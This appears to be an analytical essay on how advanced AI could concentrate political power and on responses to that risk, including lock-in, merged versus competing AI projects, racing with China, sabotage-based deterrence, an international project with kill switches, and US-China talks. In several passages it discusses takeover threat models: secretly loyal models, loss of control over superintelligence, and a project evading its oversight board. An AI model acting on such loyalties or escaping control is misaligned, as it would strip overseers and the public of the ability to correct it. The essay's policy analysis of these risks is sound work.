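A president could also weaken the checks on his power gradually, without a coup. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former Justice Department lawyer, thinks AI nearly as capable as today's would be enough. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), he names five ways AI could concentrate power in the White House. AI attacks could justify permanent emergency powers, automated propaganda could drown out critics, and secret military systems could act too fast for Congress to oversee. AI could also enforce the law completely and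 let the president closely control every agency. These last two would do the most to remove the human discretion that protected people in the past.

Many American lawyers believe in a "unitary executive", the theory that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. In practice no president has had that control, because one person can't supervise nearly three million employees, who may misunderstand, delay or quietly ignore his instructions. When Eisenhower won the 1952 election, Truman predicted that the former general would give orders from the Oval Office and find that nothing happened.

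AI could give the president closer control over federal agencies. The White House could first use it to monitor employees. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email inviting them to resign. Similar software could search every memo and message for signs of dissent. The White House could then train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and require officials to check their decisions against it. This would extend the president's influence to every wetland permit and food label, including thousands he had never heard of.

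People who think elected leaders should control the government may welcome a model that enforces the president's wishes. Glennon complained that unelected managers run American security policy whoever wins the election, and such a model would largely fix that. But voters choose a president on a few large issues, and they can't be said to have approved a model's guesses about what the president wants on everything else. A system that makes all officials obey would stop them from slowing down an energy policy, but it would also stop them from refusing to audit the president's critics.

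Replacing officials with AI would be simpler than monitoring them. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect AI to "come for the federal workforce" sooner or later, under the current president or a later one (*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, 2026).

Congress also set harsh penalties in many laws because it expected prosecutors to pursue the worst offenders and leave trivial cases alone. AI could detect far more violations, so the same laws would become much more severe without any vote in Congress. Rozenshtein suggests that a president could even defend stricter enforcement as a duty, since the Constitution requires him to see that the laws are "faithfully executed".

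A president who enforced every law against everyone would soon be unpopular, and his own supporters would complain. It would be more tempting to detect every violation and prosecute only opponents. Suppose one person in ten breaks some federal rule each year, and that the chance is independent from year to year. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring a federal charge. The share of people with at least one violation in that time is

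1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

A government with good enough records could therefore find that about four in ten of its critics had committed a real offence. It wouldn't have to invent evidence, as the FBI did under COINTELPRO, and each case might look sound on its own.

American courts forbid prosecutors to choose defendants because of their politics, but defendants find it very hard to prove that this has happened. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that before defendants can see the government's files, they must show that it could have charged similar people and didn't. If the government used AI software to find violations, a log of every violation found would be excellent evidence of this, provided a judge could obtain it.

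Rozenshtein proposes that Congress require its own approval before agencies use the most capable systems, and that declared emergencies expire after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renews them. He is less confident in these remedies than in his diagnosis. A president can veto limits on his own power, but such limits would be easier to pass before a president comes to rely on the systems, or while each party fears that the other will use them next.

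### Why such a regime might last

Dictatorships usually end because someone removes the dictator, because he dies and his successors want something different, or because foreigners intervene. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask whether AI could prevent all three. They conclude that a sufficiently dominant institution with AGI could probably pursue the same aims for millions of years, but they don't predict whether people will choose to do this.

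The institution would first need a record of what its founders wanted. Written constitutions are poor records because their framers, such as those of 1787, can't be asked about later developments like facial recognition. An AI could question a founder for years about thousands of hypothetical cases, then apply his views to new ones long after his death.

It would also need to keep this record free of errors. Suppose it stores three copies, each with an independent probability *p* of being wrong about a particular detail, and always goes with the majority. The chance that the majority is wrong is

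3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

If *p* is 1%, that is about one in 3,400. With five copies it falls to about one in 100,000. Storing the copies in different places protects them from fires and earthquakes. But voting works only if the copies go wrong independently, because copies that all have the same flaw will make the same mistake.

AI would also have to do the work of the regime's officials and soldiers without developing other aims. Human successors rarely believe exactly what the founder believed. Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping abandoned much of Mao's economic policy within a few years of Mao's death. To prevent similar changes, an AI administration could restart an original copy of the system before every important decision and have it review the decision. It could also forbid inquiry that might change the system's aims. That would hold back its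 science and philosophy, but a regime without competitors could tolerate this.

Finally, the regime would need enough power to stop anyone from overthrowing it. In the paper's scenario, most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution, or one group already dominates everyone else. A dictator who controlled only the United States would be weaker, because foreign governments could shelter exiles, broadcast news and perhaps build stronger AI. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that Soviet officials lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

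An obedient army would help an ordinary dictator more than a long life would. The paper cites an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer, presumably because rivals remove most dictators before they die of old age. But Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right, since a well-organised party can survive its rivals for decades but still has to replace its leaders.

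All this assumes that somebody learns how to give AI lasting aims, which nobody can yet do reliably. If people build far more capable AI without solving this problem, Forethought thinks the likely result is unintended rule by AI, which would be no better for pluralism. The founders might also want to be able to change their minds, and if the system allowed that, other people could argue about it and try to influence it.

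The first few decades matter more for politics than the millions of years that might follow. A regime might first secure itself for 20 years, then use that time to secure itself for 200, without ever announcing a final decision. Its opponents might not recognise their last chance to remove it.

People might use the same AI methods to prevent any future government from abolishing elections or restoring slavery, while leaving everything else for later voters to decide. This would still be a form of entrenchment, but it would protect people's ability to correct their mistakes.

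### One project or several

Whether the United States should merge its AI companies depends partly on the danger of entrenchment. Aschenbrenner wants a single project under the military chain of command, because he trusts old institutions more than company heads. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, compares a single project with several competing ones.

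| | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Power | No rival at home can check its systems or expose abuses, and it works closely with the president | More people have strong AI, though each company's head is still powerful |
| Security | Fewer systems to protect, but thieves have more reason to attack | More ways in, unless the government sets high standards or provides protection |
| Racing at home | Mostly ends | Continues, though rules can slow it and companies may compete on safety |
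| Racing with China | The lead may grow, or China may respond by merging its own projects | No merger for China to answer |

Competition with China is not a clear argument for or against merging the American AI companies into one government project. Merging them would pool their chips and might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to work on safety. But a large bureaucracy might innovate more slowly, and China might work faster or steal more. If Congress had paid for the project in order to beat China, a president might also find it politically harder to pause when development became dangerous, even if the lead left enough time.

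The risk of concentrated power is a reason to keep several AI projects rather than merge them into one. If one company makes its models secretly loyal to someone, experts at another company might find out. With a single project, everyone able to check the systems would work for the project, and they would probably use its AI to help them. Every ministry and army unit would also depend on the same supplier, so one hidden flaw could affect them all. A single project would also have less reason to let others use its best work, because it would not have to compete for customers.

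Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They stress how unsure they are, and say that no one should be very confident a merger would be good.

Aschenbrenner can reasonably reply that the danger of secret loyalties comes mainly from company heads, and that his plan would take the technology out of their hands. A president has to answer to voters, Congress and the courts, while a founder with special voting shares may answer to almost no one. But the government could constrain company heads by regulating several companies closely, without putting the technology under one official. Aschenbrenner also relies on officers to refuse some orders, and his project would build AI that could replace those officers.

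Competing companies can check one another, but they don't necessarily check a government that can buy from any of them. Still, the public learned about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon because Anthropic was an independent company that could refuse. If its researchers had been government employees on a secret project, their objection would probably have stayed classified.

If the government does merge the companies, it could build in some protection. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether to merge them but suggests how to run a merged project. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block new models. Staff could raise concerns through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have a plan for responding to any attempt by its own people to seize power.

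A civilian board can still turn on dissenters, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with Oppenheimer. Members of an AI board would also need much stronger protection from dismissal than the privacy board's members had in 2025. Hadshar and Davidson say they have seen no adequate plan for stopping a project with enormous power from ignoring its board.

### Would superintelligence end democracy whoever builds it?

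Some people, including the LessWrong commenter sanyer, think these details hardly matter because whoever controlled a superintelligence could ignore courts and voters in any country. Suppose the head of a government laboratory controlled the first superintelligence and refused to give it up. Congress could pass a law and the president could send troops, but neither could make him obey. Elections might continue, but only for as long as he allowed them.

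An AI system that could disarm China, which has nuclear missiles and one of the world's largest armies, could surely also overcome the United States Capitol Police, who protect Congress. A stronger case that a lead would protect Americans from foreign rivals is therefore also a stronger reason to doubt that courts and Congress could restrain whoever controls it. People who want a lead because it would be decisive can reply that the power would belong to the American state as a whole and not to any one person, but someone would have to arrange for it to be shared.

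The claim also assumes that one group gets far ahead of everyone else, including people who have slightly older systems. Here is a crude way to see how far ahead it would have to be. Let *s* be the group's share of the available computing power, and let *k* be how much more its AI can do with each chip than other people's can. It outweighs all the others together if

*k* > (1 − *s*) / *s*.

A company with a fifth of the chips would need AI more than four times as effective as everyone else's to outmatch them combined, while a merged project with half the chips would need only a slight advantage. This calculation simply adds up each group's strength. In a real conflict, an attacker may need only one unguarded weakness, and the other groups may fail to cooperate. But the calculation shows why slow progress and widely spread computing power would make a takeover harder, and why a merger would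 make it easier.

Sharing access to the best AI is one reply to the claim that a lead could entrench power. A president would gain much less from a superhuman political strategist if the opposition, the courts and the newspapers had the same one. Forethought would share this kind of advice widely, but would restrict the ability to design weapons and have several public bodies supervise it. Hacking tools would go first to the people who protect important networks. These distinctions are sensible but hard to maintain, because a system that can plan an election campaign may also be able to plan an attack. Giving dangerous tools to a few dozen trusted institutions would still spread power far more than giving them to one, without making them available to everyone, including terrorists.

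Another response is to divide control of the machines. Each officer could command a small group of robots, so a president would still need many people's cooperation to use a large force. Alternatively, a large force could act only after several officials had approved its orders, and a court could veto them. These checks would be too slow for missile defence, but speed matters much less for rules about using force at home, because few emergencies there require a large armed force within the hour. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could then put down a rebellion, which is the situation where soldiers' ability to refuse orders has mattered most.

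AI could also strengthen courts and legislatures. Investigators in the 1970s needed months to work through FBI and CIA files, and they could read only a fraction of what the agencies had. A congressional committee with good AI could search millions of records in a day, compare them with officials' testimony, and ask better questions. A poor defendant could have legal help as good as the government's. But Congress would need both the right to see the records and its own AI to read them, since a committee that relied on the executive's AI could be misled. Better analysis also can't make a president obey a court. In Seoul, lawmakers knew what Yoon was doing, but they still depended on soldiers refusing to drag them out.

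These replies give reason to doubt that superintelligence would end democracy no matter who builds it. But the safeguards they propose take time to put in place, and a group that already had a decisive advantage could refuse them. If AI improves over many years and several groups stay close to the front, legislatures have a reasonable chance to act. If one secret project goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within a year, as Aschenbrenner thinks possible, most of the safeguards would have to exist beforehand.

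The last possibility is to have the AI protect the constitution and refuse anyone who tries to overthrow it, as the developers of law-following AI hope. This might work where human institutions had become too weak, but it would make mistakes in the rules very hard to correct. An AI that enforced the American Constitution of 1787 exactly as written would have protected the return of escaped slaves to their owners. It would also have had to accept amendments and judge whether each was genuine. A faction that wanted to seize power would then have a strong reason to try to change how the AI made that judgment.

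## Whether one country must lead

An American lead in AI strong enough to protect the country from China could also help someone in Washington or Silicon Valley rule over Americans. Whether to seek that lead depends on how likely each danger is, and on whether an arrangement with no single leading country would work as well.

### Sufficient, necessary or merely helpful

People who favour an American lead may mean that it would be enough to preserve pluralism, that pluralism can't survive without it, or only that it would improve the odds. Different evidence counts against each claim.

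The claim that an American lead is enough to preserve pluralism would be false if Americans led in AI and still lost the ability to replace their rulers. That hasn't happened, but American democracy ratings fell sharply in 2025 while American companies led. Both Aschenbrenner and Amodei want safeguards as well as a lead, so few people seem to think a lead is enough by itself.

A single workable alternative would refute the claim that preserving pluralism requires one country to lead. Pluralism survived the later Cold War, when Soviet nuclear forces roughly matched American ones and neither country could disarm the other. Free countries could therefore stay free without the strongest of them dominating every rival, though American strength may still have been necessary, since American protection mattered a great deal to West Germany and Japan. People who think AI is different have to explain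 why such a balance couldn't last, and they usually argue that superintelligence would give its first holder a decisive advantage.

To refute the weaker claim that a lead is helpful, a critic has to show that the policies needed to get the lead do more harm than the lead does good. Most of the real disagreement is about whether they do.

Even if a Chinese lead in AI would be bad, an American lead is necessary only if one of the two countries has to lead. Altman assumed that one of them must when he wrote that there was no third option.

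### A rough calculation

Suppose for now that either the United States or China will gain a lead large enough to shape everyone else's politics. Let *L* be the chance that the United States does, *u* the chance that pluralism survives if so, and *c* the chance that it survives a Chinese lead. The overall chance of survival is

*Lu* + (1 − *L*)*c*.

Nobody knows these chances, so the numbers here are invented. If *L* is 0.70, *u* is 0.60 and *c* is 0.10, the probability that pluralism survives is 0.45. Now suppose that racing raises *L* to 0.85, but the secrecy and emergency powers of a race lower *u* to 0.50. The probability that pluralism survives falls slightly, to 0.44, even though the United States is much more likely to win.

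If *L*′ is the higher chance of an American lead, racing helps only when *u* falls by less than

(*L*′ − *L*)(*u* − *c*) / *L*′ = 0.15 × 0.50 / 0.85 ≈ 0.09.

The answer depends heavily on what one thinks of the two countries. Someone who starts with *u* at 0.90 could accept a fall of 14 points, while someone who gives pluralism a 30% chance under a Chinese lead, but agrees with the other starting numbers, could accept only about five. The record of American agencies and the danger of entrenchment bear on *u*, and China's treatment of its critics bears on *c*.

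Now add a third outcome, in which no country dominates. Say that it has a 30% chance without a race, that the United States leads with a chance of 50% and China with 20%, and that pluralism survives half the time when nobody dominates. With *u* and *c* at their original values, the total is

0.50 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.47.

Suppose racing again raises the American chance by 15 points, taking five from China and ten from a balance in which nobody dominates. Racing is then worthwhile only if *u* falls by less than about 0.05, roughly half the earlier figure, because in this example an American lead is much better for pluralism than a Chinese lead but only slightly better than a balance. If pluralism were safer in a balance than under an American lead, each point taken from the balance would make things worse.

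This leaves out a lot, including the possibility that a race starts a war or that pluralism survives in some countries but not others. The third outcome still matters most in practice because it describes the world of 2026, where the United States leads by months but does not dominate other countries.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs used to justify a race to build superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. These beliefs are that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. The paper examines what would follow if both beliefs were true, without defending either.

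One consequence is a risk of war. If Chinese leaders thought an American system could disable their nuclear forces, they would have good reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the system was finished. They might use hackers or conventional missiles and gamble that Washington wouldn't reply with nuclear weapons.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a large risk of a Chinese attack. China might not notice how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no need to race. Washington might hide the project, which would be hard given the electricity, chips and researchers it would use. Or China might expect to win, but that means a close race with no time for safety. If Chinese agents can steal the work, the United States loses its lead, while security strong enough to stop them gives China more reason to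 attack.

Another consequence is a greater risk of losing control of the AI. Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if it improves too quickly for rivals to respond, and that speed leaves researchers little time to develop ways to control it. A race also draws people and money away from that work. If the AI could defeat the armed forces of a great power, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it.

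The last danger is domestic. Whoever could defeat China's army could probably also overpower their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman add that a rushed project would have to work in secret, so the public would have no say in its arrangements for controlling what it built.

This argument is strong against Aschenbrenner, who holds both beliefs, because the long lead he relies on for safety would give China the most reason to attack. It is much weaker against someone who wants only an ordinary lead. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States can keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

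Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race needs a finish line, and they note that there is no race for GDP. If there is no decisive advantage to win, coming second is much less frightening. They also set out the better arguments for racing, which are that researchers may need very capable models to learn how to control them, and that each year of delay postpones cures and economic growth that people badly want.

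### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Two countries might both see that a race is dangerous and still race, if each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it to describe how advocates of racing see the situation. Katzke and Futerman think the two countries instead face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

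| What happens | Payoff to a country in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to a country in the trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and matter only for their ranking. The other numbers come from Katzke and Futerman, whose table matches their argument only if each cell lists the column player's payoff first.

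In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). So both race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. In the trust dilemma, a country still does better by racing if its rival races, but it loses a great deal by racing if its rival holds back. The trust dilemma therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both countries hold back and one where both race.

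The trust dilemma also tells us how much trust a country needs. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a country should hold back if

10*p* > *p* + 1, or *p* > 1/9.

On these numbers, a government that gave its rival just a 12% chance of restraint should hold back. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the government would need to be more than 50% sure of its rival's restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust would be enough to justify holding back. The case for cooperation therefore depends on how bad governments think a race would be, and the payoff of 10 is only illustrative.

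Katzke and Futerman admit that a government could see the danger to humanity and still choose to build. Suppose American officials think that if they build superintelligence, there is a 10% chance they will lose control of it. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control themselves, even if China keeps control. They will build, because 10% is less than 20%. If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, the American decision to build raises the risk to humanity from 2% to 10%. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would change the officials' minds.

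A harder problem is that leaders make these choices, and their interests can differ from their country's. Concentrated power is the greatest danger to pluralism, but leaders have the least reason to fear it. Katzke and Futerman count it as a drawback of winning, but a president who expected to hold that power might see it as a benefit and so prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. Xi already rules without competitive elections, so weaker checks and balances wouldn't worry him.

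### How good must verification be?

A government that wants to hold back still has to know whether its rival is doing so. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal military secrets too. In later work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy.

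Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general fails both tests. But they think a superintelligence project would pass, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and because nobody yet depends on the product. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and chips that report how they are used could provide further evidence.

Monitoring is difficult because the largest data centres also serve ordinary customers, and AI companies increasingly use their own models to do AI research. A satellite can show that a building is full of chips, but not whether they are being used to answer questions about tax returns or to design the next model. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make control harder.

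*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of their argument, replies that verification needn't be perfect. If both countries strongly prefer to avoid a race, each needs only reasonable confidence that the other is complying. This is right, but verification must also detect cheating early. A country with two years before the cheater gains an advantage has time to respond, but it may be tempted to resort to bombing if it has only two weeks.

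### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the same danger of attack as a deterrent. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They think the major powers may soon be in a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. No country would try, because each would expect this response.

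The rivals would start with spying and covert hacking, perhaps corrupting a training run. They could then attack power supplies openly, and would bomb data centres only if milder measures failed. To keep this stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build large data centres away from cities. They say they are analysing incentives that states already have, and deny that they are calling for attacks.

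If deterrence worked, no country could impose its political system on the rest. That would protect free countries from foreign rule, but it would not help people in China. Deterrence could also harm pluralism inside the United States, because a permanent threat of sabotage gives security agencies a reason to guard the labs, vet their staff and classify their work. Lasswell's garrison state sustained itself through war scares, and this arrangement would produce many of them.

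*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists conditions that such deterrence would have to meet. Governments must set clear limits, explain them to one another, and be able to monitor them. They must also be able and willing to wreck a project. Security at the labs must be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to see what is going on and interfere. Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down the labs would not meet this last condition.

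MAIM also differs greatly from nuclear deterrence, in which a country retaliates after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a government has to act before the superintelligence exists, based on intelligence reports about what a company's software might become. It could easily attack too late, or attack a project that was never a threat.

### An international project

Several countries could instead build the most advanced AI together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Its board would decide what the AI obeyed, and nobody outside the project could resist it. MacAskill and Hadshar would therefore like several governments to share control, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

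They prefer a coalition of democracies to a project open to every country on equal terms. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the military. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join a coalition, which is better but still worrying for an institution that might end up ruling the world.

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill drafts a treaty modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and other countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The AI project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to making advanced chips. China could join later as an ordinary member.

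The project would hire one or more companies to do the work. Members would ban training runs above a set size (10²⁷ calculations at first) unless the project approved and supervised them. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major questions, including when to release a model and what limits to put on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. Those limits should stop the model from being loyal to any one country or person.

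MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States. The leaders of every founding country could trigger kill switches in the data centres, and each country would hold only part of the encrypted model. The arrangement would be temporary, and a permanent one would replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

Washington might agree because it would share the cost, recruit foreign researchers more easily and secure its supply of chips. Its partners would also have some leverage. The Netherlands, for example, could refuse to export the machines that print the most advanced chips.

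The project's main attraction for pluralism is that a leader would have to corrupt or ignore officials in nine countries before taking over. This protection goes further than Amodei's coalition lead, which divides power among democracies but gives none of them a way to switch off the others' AI. But the project would still be a monopoly, and it would remove the independent companies that might expose its faults. A president could also try to seize the half of it on American soil. MacAskill suspects that the United States might refuse the kill switches. As a fallback, he suggests that each founding country own a share of the chips and be able to destroy only its own share.

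He presents all this tentatively and says he has become more hesitant since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI progress driven by software alone will be fairly modest, and that ordinary commercial pressure will make AI do what people intend. If he is right, the world has much less need for such a project. He also accepts that the plan underrepresents most of humanity, but doubts that the United States would join on fairer terms.

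### A verified slowdown

A slowdown requires less of governments than a joint project, since each country would keep its own companies and only limit what they train. Katzke and Futerman would confine a treaty to the most advanced general-purpose systems and deal separately with others, such as military drones. They think a treaty on all AI would fail because inspectors would have to look at almost everything.

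Slower progress would give legislatures time to pass the safeguards needed before anyone has overwhelming power. It would also preserve the present balance of power, including one-party rule in China. Much would depend on whom a treaty exempted. If it restricted companies but not armies and intelligence agencies, the most capable AI would end up in the institutions that are hardest for the public to watch.

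Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that nobody could verify or enforce a moratorium. Some treaty supporters accept that enforcement might be brutal. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Katzke and Futerman think such force is unnecessary, because once leaders understand how dangerous a race is, fear of the resulting conflict will be enough. Their argument may hold for two governments that share their view of the risks, but it doesn't address a government that does not share it.

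The United States could also slow down somewhat without China's agreement, though this would be a weaker slowdown than a joint one. If ChinaTalk is right about how closely Chinese labs follow American ones, the United States would lose little of its lead.

### A rough balance

Countries could also go on as they are without a treaty, with several close to the frontier and capable models free to download. An opposition party or a small country could run its own copy of a good model, and no foreign company or president could cut off its access. Katzke and Futerman note that rivals can probably keep up with the leader if progress stays gradual.

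But widely available models also help autocrats. A dictator can download the same software as his opponents and has more police to act on what it finds. Equal access to a model doesn't mean equal power, since whoever has more chips can run more copies. And a balance between countries can leave the people inside them with no way to replace their rulers.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object mainly that open models put dangerous abilities in the hands of terrorists, whom nobody can deter by threatening their data centres. This is a good reason to hold back models that could help someone make a biological weapon, but a much weaker reason to restrict other models. A more basic weakness of relying on a balance is that it lasts only while progress is slow enough for others to keep up, and no treaty or institution would exist to restore it if one project suddenly pulled ahead.

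### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Recent talks between the American and Chinese governments give some idea of which alternatives are politically possible. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries nevertheless agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

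The Trump administration showed little interest until spring 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. In September Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and to a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing wrote "AI".

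Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

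Even a simple alert system takes a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. A likely case would be an AI agent that broke into websites in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

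Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. In the same interview, he said American labs had to keep their lead. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

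The promise about military AI is welcome, but it has no published text or means of verification. It also does little to preserve the kind of human refusal that saved South Korea's parliament. One loyal general could satisfy a rule that a human must take part, whereas the refusal in South Korea depended on many soldiers and officials, any of whom could hesitate.

Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain AI, and would not let it happen. While he holds this view, it rules out a treaty to slow AI development, and probably an international project with kill switches controlled by other countries.

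The talks are still evidence that the two countries can cooperate on AI to some extent. The countries have made two agreements about weapons in two years, under American presidents of both parties. An incident channel could stop a government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack, which would make any balance or system of deterrence safer. Officials who compare testing methods would also learn some of what they'd need to verify a slowdown. But so far neither government has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become.

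Much also depends on Trump and Xi personally. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump as telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, while Xi has no fixed date for leaving office.
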